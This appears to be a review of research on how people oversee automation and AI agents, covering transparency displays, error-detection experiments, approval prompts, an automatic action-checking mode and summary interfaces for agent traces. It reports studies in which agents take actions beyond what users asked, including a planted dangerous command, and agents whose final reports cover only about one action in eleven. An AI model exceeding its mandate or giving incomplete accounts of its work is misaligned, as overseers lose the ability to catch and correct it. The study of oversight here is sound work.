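*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021 that involved safety-critical work. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met the criteria, the oldest from 2014. More than half came from military research. The papers reported statistics too inconsistently to pool, so the review records the direction of each result but not its size.

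The studies generally added information in steps, for example by showing an agent's plan, then its reasons, then its predictions. The results depended on the participants' task.

| Participants' job | Studies | Situation awareness with more information | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better decisions; mixed effects on speed |
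| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Mixed | Rarely measured |

The evidence is most useful on how people judge automation's proposals, because experimenters can count right and wrong answers. Three studies of this task found that people with more information were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and one found no effect. In another study, airline pilots checked the automation's proposed diversions less when the display explained them. The number of checks doesn't show whether the pilots were complacent or whether the explanation had already given them some of the information they would have checked.

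Among the supervision studies, two drone experiments had clearly good results. People understood the situation better when the screen showed a drone's past and projected flight path, or when the drone sent messages about what it could and could not do. The exception was a study in which people put a robot back on its track whenever it strayed, where more information raised their workload ratings without improving anything else. The increase was mainly in "physical" workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

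The monitoring studies ought to be the most relevant to someone watching an agent run, but hardly any measured whether a better display would help people step in, because their participants did not have to.

Only nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and one of them measured it in two ways that gave conflicting results. Participants who saw more of the agent's reasoning answered more questions correctly during pauses in the simulation, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. Self-ratings can evidently miss real improvements in awareness as well as real gaps.

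Twelve studies used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but two of these tested ordinary car drivers, leaving one study of nuclear operators and one of airline pilots. This limits how well the review's findings apply to the analyst with the sales forecast. A student can check a proposal against rules learned that morning, but the analyst can also judge whether the rules make sense. Showing reasons might therefore help the analyst more than it helped the students, or it might help less if the analyst already knows what to look for.

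### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

The nuclear study is the most informative of the 17, because it tested professionals and produced both good and bad results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator. (They also ran the 2020 study that found no penalty from greater automation.)

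The first two experiments dealt with small automatic devices found throughout a plant. Controllers hold a temperature or pressure at its set value, interlocks block dangerous actions, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. An operator may not notice that one of these devices has acted, and may then misread the state of the plant. The researchers added signs of automatic activity next to the affected components on the plant displays. They also added detailed displays for the controllers and programs, and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

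According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with these additions responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more deviations, and met more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also found the work less complex. Their ratings of their own awareness did not change in the first experiment, where the messages identified the failed equipment but not the cause. The ratings rose in the second, where the messages also gave the cause.

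In the third experiment, the 2009 study, automation started up the whole plant and did basic monitoring while everything was normal, and operators helped with failures. The new displays were two extra screens that showed the current step in the sequence, the actions still to come, past and present activity, and any alerts. Without these screens, operators had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's readings.

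The operators' awareness, workload and success in reaching their goals were about the same with or without these screens. But with the screens, they detected fewer deviations and verified less of the information about the plant. The review suggests that following the agent left the operators with less capacity to follow the plant, and that the separate screens drew their attention.

Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to overseeing an AI agent. The automation carried out a long, multi-step task, and people intervened only when something went wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the operators were not used to automation that took active control of the whole plant, much as many office workers are new to agents. The extra screens showed roughly what an agent's activity feed shows: the plan, the log, the current step and the warnings. According to the review, they showed mostly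 what the automation was doing and little about why.

However, the plant's automation followed written procedures, while an agent makes up its plan as it goes. The operators could also look at the plant itself at any time, whereas the analyst who comes back from a meeting may have only the agent's account until they open the table.

The third experiment doesn't show why the benefit disappeared, because it changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, and measured awareness differently. It also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, any of which could have obscured a modest effect. Separate screens are probably not the whole explanation, since the first two experiments also had some, although their displays also showed the automation's activity at the place where it had an effect.

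Designers of agent displays could copy that feature. An activity feed might list "removed 4,100 unmatched rows" among 600 other lines. A display closer to those in the first two experiments would mark the gap in the sales table, where the analyst would see it while looking at the monthly totals. Nobody knows whether this would have improved the results of the third experiment, but the supervisor would at least not have to choose between watching the agent and watching the work.

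Showing less is not always safer. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the software that contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In both accidents the sensor was faulty, and the pilots struggled against a system that had no display and was not in their flight manual. Yet electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and drivers are better off for it. The obvious difference is whether a person may have to step in. A display for an AI agent can therefore leave out its choice of chart colours but needs to show its choice to delete records.

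### When more reasoning helped and when it didn't

Like the analyst, people operating several vehicles at once have to judge an agent's plan without working it out from scratch. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Everyone used three displays. The first showed basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its predictions and how uncertain they were. Participants completed eight missions with each display, and the agent was wrong on three of every eight.

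People made better decisions when the display showed them more. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that they took no longer to respond and found the work no more demanding. This is good evidence that explanations can help people reject bad plans. But the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so we can't tell whether better awareness was the reason.

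The experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had a less encouraging result. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated landscape. Icons on a map marked possible dangers such as fog, traffic or an attack, and messages from a commander indicated whether they were real. When the convoy approached a possible danger, an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation. The analysis of the first experiment included 60 people and left out three others who had fallen asleep during the session.

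RoboLeader's suggestions were right 66% of the time, and the researchers treated accepting a wrong one as a sign of complacency. One group received only the suggestions, a second also received the reason for each, and a third received both, along with the time at which RoboLeader had received its information.

In the first experiment, participants knew about dangers on their current route but nothing about the alternative. Showing only the reason made complacency less common without slowing people down or adding to their workload. Adding the time of the report brought back some of the complacency and lowered performance. The researchers had predicted this because they expected too much information to overload people. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, explains the result by the ambiguity of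 the time. A report's age should matter, since fog clears, but participants presumably found it hard to judge when a report was too old to rely on.

Ambiguity is the more useful explanation for a designer. A word limit would not have prevented the problem, because the time added very little text. An agent's display could easily repeat the mistake, for example by reporting that the agent matched customer records "with a similarity of 0.87". Few supervisors would know whether that is good. Showing three of the doubtful matches would probably be more helpful.

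In the second experiment, participants also had information about dangers on the alternative route. Showing the agent's reason then made little difference to complacency, although adding the time still seemed to encourage it. Wright found that people rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions when they knew about both routes, whatever the display showed about its reasoning, but more rejections are not always better, since most of the suggestions were right. The comparison suggests that explanations matter most to people who have no other way to check the agent. For example, an analyst who has last year's refund total may need the agent's reasons less than one who doesn't.

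According to the 2022 review, no study found worse decisions with more information. That finding doesn't cover Wright's convoy experiments, because none of the proposal-judging tasks in the review resembles them.

Bhaskara compared five other experiments from the same period and found that adding reasons to the display usually improved performance, while the results for uncertainty were mixed. Mercado's participants found the display easier to use when it included reasons and uncertainty, but participants in a similar experiment found it harder to use once uncertainty was included. In a third study, reasons and predictions improved people's awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

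Skraaning and colleagues attributed the mixed results partly to differences in experimental design. Researchers who used the same three-level model of transparency put different information at the same level, so experiments on "level 2" in two laboratories may not test the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence too inconsistent to call the model validated.

### Ship navigators and army pilots

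Two more recent experiments tested professionals and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators a system that steers a vessel clear of other ships and shallow water. The navigators studied 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four versions, which showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

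The navigators had better situation awareness with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but the fuller displays removed this effect. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided when the display also showed why, and the researchers warn against assuming that the benefits extend to situations where a few seconds matter.

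The result is encouraging for AI agents in one respect, because an extra minute would seldom matter to someone reviewing a finished forecast. But the navigators' task was to interpret the display, and people are almost certain to answer questions about a system's reasoning somewhat better when the display shows that reasoning. Noticing that the system has overlooked a boat is harder, and the published summary reports no measure of that.

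Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators doing four tasks on one screen. A program estimated their workload, and automation could take over some of the work. In half of the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and its reasons. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose when to hand over a task or the automation took it without asking.

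Showing the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring their systems, understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. But choosing when to hand over a task helped them keep track of it. This effect was larger, with an η² of 0.58 compared with 0.29 for the display (η² is a measure of how much of the variation in results a factor accounts for). The two figures are for slightly different aspects of awareness, so the comparison is only rough.

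The results of the two experiments may have differed because the navigators had more attention to spare. They could concentrate on the display, while the aviators already had four other things to look at. If this is right, the same overview could help an analyst who has set aside 20 minutes for the forecast but hinder one who is monitoring four agents. Other explanations are possible, including that the aviators' display was not very good.

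The effect of choosing fits with the older experiments, in which people did better after a failure if they had kept making some of the decisions. This is a reason to be careful about replacing requests for permission with notices. A notice that the agent has switched the shop to a new database contains as much information as a request for permission to switch it, but it doesn't require the supervisor to decide anything. Requests lose this advantage when there are too many of them, because a supervisor who gets 200 a day won't really be deciding either.

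Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasons by default and showing them selectively or on demand, which is close to a layered display. However, they compared only displays with and without the reasons, so their recommendation is untested.

### Explanations always shown and explanations on demand

Hardly anyone has tested layered displays with conventional automation. The most direct comparison is a bachelor's thesis, Negrilă (2024), *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*. Forty people supervised a robot. One group saw its visual explanations all the time, and the other had to ask for them. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how satisfied they were with the explanations, but with about 20 people in each, the study was likely to detect only a large difference. The published summary gives no results for workload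 or for how well people caught the robot's mistakes.

In the multi-vehicle simulation by Vered and colleagues, people who could request explanations as needed trusted the agent more than people who had to step through them in a fixed order, and they performed at least as well. This is a good argument against making people go through a series of screens to reach the one they need. Neither group had everything in view, so the study doesn't show that hiding information is better than displaying it.

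Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) came closer to testing a short overview in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They showed people 90-second recordings of drones searching for a missing person, with explanations of changes in the drones' behaviour, such as flying lower because of mist. They had first tried detailed explanations on students, 83% of whom could not follow everything when several events happened at once. They then changed the display to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low, and otherwise just a short label on the map.

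They tested the new version on 78 online workers, who each watched one of five recordings, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In three of the recordings, two drones reported events at almost the same time. The researchers compared two of these three and found that 64% of the workers understood both events with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The recordings were not identical, and so few workers watched each one that the gap amounts to only a handful of people. Median workload was almost the same, at 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

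Brief explanations may help people keep up with events, but they did not make people good at spotting a drone's mistakes. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed the object was a person. The online workers answered only 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which the drone was right. In the two recordings the researchers compared, only about 20% of the workers said they had looked at both drones' video feeds.

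Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made people more inclined to accept whatever the drones reported. That is plausible, but every version of the display included some explanation, so the study can't show what people would have believed without one.

The study also illustrates a risk in letting a system's confidence control which layers appear. In one recording, a drone falsely detected mist with high confidence. Because its confidence was high, the display left out the detailed explanation, which would have included pictures from the drone's camera. The same problem would occur if an agent interpreted blank consent fields as "yes" with high confidence.

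The evidence on on-demand explanations therefore consists mostly of trust ratings and a few small differences in understanding. It does not show how often people open an explanation, whether this saves them effort, or, most importantly, whether they open one when something is wrong.

### Better awareness and better detection

These displays are meant to help people catch more of the automation's failures by understanding it better. Few experiments measured both understanding and failure detection.

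| Experiment | Awareness with the fuller display | Detecting or correcting problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, first experiment | No change | Better |
| Nuclear, second experiment | Better (self-rated) | Better |
| Nuclear, whole-plant automation | No change | No better, and fewer deviations detected |
| Multi-vehicle planning | Not measured | Better |
| Ship navigators | Better | Not reported |
| Army aviators | Worse | Worse monitoring |

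Four experiments measured both awareness and detection. In two of them, detection changed while awareness did not, and in none did the two move in opposite directions. The measures of awareness may have been too crude, especially the self-ratings in the first nuclear experiment. Or the displays may have helped in a simpler way, such as by putting a warning where people were already looking. Either way, a higher awareness score on its own is weak evidence that a supervisor would catch more errors.

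Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people online videos of a self-driving car in unexpected situations and tested their awareness with questions. They report that explanations of what the car had detected and how it had interpreted the situation improved awareness and trust. But the participants had no way to take over, so the study did not test whether they would have done so in time.

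Awareness scores may also overstate a display's benefit, because a more detailed display often contains the answers to the experimenter's questions. The analyst could correctly report how many rows the agent removed, and by what rule, without realizing that they were refunds. In a fairer test, the experimenter would ask what is wrong with the forecast or whether to send it.

As in the older laboratory experiments, errors were unusually common. Mercado's agent was wrong on 37.5% of missions and RoboLeader on 34% of suggestions, so participants had good reason to read the explanations. These experiments don't show whether the displays would still help a supervisor whose agent makes one mistake in 2,000 actions.

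Experiments in which each participant meets only one error need many participants. If 30% of people catch the error with one display and 50% with another, an experiment needs about 93 people per display to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is far more licensed nuclear operators or army aviators than most laboratories can recruit, though it is not many for an experiment on office workers using an AI agent.

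## Experiments on whether people catch AI agents' errors

To test whether people catch AI agents' errors, researchers give them an agent's flawed work, or slip a dangerous request in among its routine ones, and count how many people notice. One of these experiments had 1,053 participants. Participants often do poorly, but the reasons vary, and some have little to do with automation.

### Code that passed the checks

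Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory experiment on 36 people who could program in Python. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent error and one that visibly failed. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over, and they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

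Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). After each task, they rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5. People who had fixed the error were only slightly more confident, so a supervisor's confidence would give almost no warning of a missed error.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but the experiment made this easy. A comment beside the failed check pointed out the problem, and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

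The researchers also traced how far each person got with each silent error.

| How far the participant got | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the agent had broken | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
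| Fixed the error | 28 |

Only six of the 43 misses involved no extra checking. The most common problem was checking that could not have revealed the error. One participant said of the supplied tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Five people produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it. They are the clearest cases of poor comprehension, because the information they needed was on the screen.

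One task resembled the analyst's sales forecast. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this error 75% of the time, the highest rate for any task, compared with 8% on the hardest task. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The refund task may also have been easier than the analyst's, because its instructions distinguished refunds from other charges.

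More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so those groups fixed about two errors out of 12 and eight out of 14, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results show that a lack of skill makes errors harder to catch, but not that using agents causes people to lose skill. The beginners might have missed the same errors in a colleague's code.

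Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error, so the difference overstates the benefit of checking for longer. People also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the error. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Self-rated thoroughness might therefore be more useful than self-rated confidence, although finding an error could itself make people feel that they had been thorough.

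### Whether a failure makes people more careful

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They made extra checks about as often in the second round, but they recognized the error in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said that an unexpected failure had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain some of the improvement. Few supervisors at work get a prompt and complete list of the errors they missed.

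A visible failure may have a similar but short-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the very next task after the failure, but only one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This pattern would fit complacency if a single success were enough to restore trust.

The evidence for it is fragile, though. Only six people had the correct task in between. The two groups also faced different mixes of tasks, although the difference in how often they fixed errors remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The two groups together fixed 13 of 35 errors (37%), but the paper gives 40% for all silent errors that followed a visible failure in the same round, which implies 14. If the extra fix belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer statistically significant on a simple test. Dissanayake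 and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Answering an approval prompt is a narrower task than reviewing code because the supervisor has to judge only one proposed action. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command did no harm.

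The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a program reviews the agent's actions instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The overlap between the two sets of decisions can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
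| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to spot too, which makes a human reviewer less useful as a backup.

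The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

But habituation during the session explains at most a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been in the habit of approving everything. Others may not have known that the command was dangerous, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Showing testers the command again afterwards and asking whether it was safe would have helped separate lack of skill from lack of attention, but Anthropic reports no such test.

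Planting one command per session kept dangerous commands suitably rare, but each tester provided only one result. The 17% and 5% figures therefore come from different testers, so the decline doesn't measure how the same testers changed as they got tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it placed the commands at random.

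Professionals would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own company's data, but it is unclear how much harder. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of prompts in everyday use, which doesn't answer the question because most real prompts are presumably harmless.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it built the automatic check and published the experiment while announcing that the check would become the default for many customers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason, and an outside research vendor recorded the testers' decisions. But the announcement doesn't list the commands or say how many harmless ones the check blocked in the experiment. That number matters because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 13.6% measures how people answer prompts during a paid coding task, and a careful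 reviewer might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An experiment from outside the AI companies had a result more favourable to human approval. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

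The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. The reported differences imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60%, and the automatic reviewer about 54%. Those who judged every action did at least as well as the automatic reviewer, and far better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also answered only 18 prompts, about everyday matters. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

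People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved a larger share of the unwanted actions than people who saw every prompt. If habituation from too many prompts had been the main problem, the group with rules should have done better. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, which would be a form of complacency, but Yan did not test for it.

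### Taking part in the planning

The older laboratory experiments suggest that people supervise better if they keep making some of the decisions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a version of this idea on 248 online participants. The study's agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. For each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or planning a trip, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, one could approve or change each action as it came up, one could do both, and one could do neither.

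Editing improved one of the three flawed plans and made all three perfect plans worse. In the plan it improved, the agent had put two currency transactions into a single step. The system carried out only one action per step, so it would leave out the second transaction. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

Approving each action helped most on the trip task, where the agent had a good plan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 22% to 23% for people who could step in and 3% to 6% for those who could not. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who could step in ended up with the wrong result.

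Across the six tasks, the agent got 54% right with no human involvement and 56% right when people took part in both stages. Involvement raised people's workload and lowered their confidence but did not make them better at judging which plans and results to trust. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because they looked plausible. If so, the main cause was that they checked too little. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Lack of skill probably contributed, since the rule about one action per step was specific to this system and participants had just learned it in a tutorial. They also had little incentive to work carefully, since the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was five pence. Participants were invited to edit a finished plan, which didn't require them to make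 a decision. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against leaving important choices, such as what to do with unmatched records, to the supervisor.

Planning may prevent errors better than it prepares people to catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed engaged. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting those that still occurred. Interviews and comments suggested that people's ability to step in depended partly on whether they could recognize a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. If so, agreeing beforehand to keep refunds could protect the analyst's forecast even if the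 analyst would have missed the deletion.

Failing to recognize such moments is more like losing situation awareness than habituation is. But people could also fail to recognize them because they are inexperienced or because the interface makes a risky click look like any other.

### What people understood, and what happens after an absence

An experiment would have to measure people's awareness to show that it was the problem. The experiments by Dissanayake, Anthropic, Yan and He did not test it directly, for example by pausing the task to ask what the agent had done and what would happen next. The main results reported for the computer-use agents are also about actions, interventions and trust, not awareness.

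Dissanayake and colleagues recorded people's eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished the errors people caught from those they missed. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people worked through a simulated rescue with guidance from a language model. Eye tracking can't establish what people understood, but it suggested that experts kept watching their surroundings while novices relied more on the AI. The researchers say this reliance may have reduced the novices' awareness.

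None of the experiments whose timing is clear tested how people take over after a long absence either, such as when someone returns from a four-hour meeting to a finished forecast. Programmers spent minutes on each task, the sessions in He's study took about half an hour, and Anthropic's testers answered prompts throughout.

A supervisor who returns after time away may have to start with the agent's own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the final report referred to only about one action in 11. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken recovered about a fifth of the record. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a good summary should leave out most routine actions, such as opening files. However, reports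 covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so a supervisor could not assume that a troubled run would come with a fuller account.

A proper test would have an agent do several hours of work that contains one silent error. Some participants would follow the run, some would return at the end, and others would do the task by hand. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the work and have the same time to find the error. Testing participants' skills beforehand would help distinguish lack of skill from loss of awareness.

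### Whether the old problem has reappeared

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same out-of-the-loop problem as earlier automation. In the experiments, people often accepted an agent's bad work, and programmers did so with confidence. But people who write code themselves also make mistakes that pass the tests. The programming experiment had no group that wrote the same code by hand, so it can't show that using the agent made anyone worse at finding errors.

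One study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), did compare people working without an agent to agents alone and to people who watched an agent and could take control. It used websites designed to trick their users, for example with a pre-ticked consent box. People working alone fell for tricks out of habit, while agents often failed to notice them or put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped to avoid the tricks, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. This is partial evidence that supervisors can help even while showing some of the strain that automation research describes.

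Habituation also occurs outside automation, as with privacy notices and security warnings, so people may approve an agent's commands out of habit even if they fully understand its work. Anthropic's result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on frequent approval prompts than for the idea that people had lost track of the agent.

People in the experiments missed errors, as the theory predicts, but the experiments have not shown that lost awareness is the main reason. The best remedy depends on the cause. If people are clicking through prompts out of habit, an automatic check may do more good than a better explanation. If they lack the skill to judge the work, someone else should review it. A layered display has the most to offer in the 23 cases where programmers made only general checks, because it could point them to an untested requirement.

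## Experiments with summaries and layered displays of AI agents' work

The programmers who made only general checks needed help deciding what else to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published in February 2026, tested displays meant to provide that help. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files.

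### Checking work with the original trace

The first study looked at how people checked the agent's work with its existing display. That display showed the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer. Beside the text, it showed a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots linked to the actions. The display therefore had layers, but people found them long and repetitive.

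Participants ran three tasks at once. In the hardest, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. The aquarium also charges Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

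In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

Many participants looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Most wanted to do other work while the agent ran, but one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back."

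### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries, each with links to annotated screenshots.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design was a short written explanation of the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the evidence for it.
- The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the agent had found the price for each member of the family.

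Participants imagined returning to a finished task and having to decide whether the answer was correct. With each design, they judged two wrong answers and one right one. They could also say there was not enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
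|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The specification's large apparent advantage over the flowchart is based on few judgements. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 15 and 9 correct judgements out of 23. Each design was also used with different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People who used the specification spent longer and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of them found it hard to follow what the agent had done from a checklist alone, and the extra checking this led to may have caught some of the errors.

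Participants liked the original trace least, but those who also ranked the displays by how well each one supported checking put it first. They apparently knew that the summaries left out something they needed.

### An overview linked to the trace

The final interface combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and highlighted the relevant part of a screenshot. The interface also had a short summary with citations, which most people ignored.

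Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface, which made this comparison fairer than the previous one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
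| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because of two right answers that people had rejected with the original trace. When people missed an error with the new interface, they were more confident in their wrong judgment.

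Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, then reduced slightly to correct for small samples. The average times for caught errors differed by 41 seconds and the spread was about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The sign is negative because the new interface took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

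| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when an error was caught | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not save time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study is too small to rule out an improvement in accuracy. The calculation also seems to treat the judgements as independent, although several came from the same person, so the uncertainty may be even larger. The study does show that people can feel more confident without catching more errors, which is similar to what happened with the 36 programmers.

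Some features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between the interfaces. Some said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

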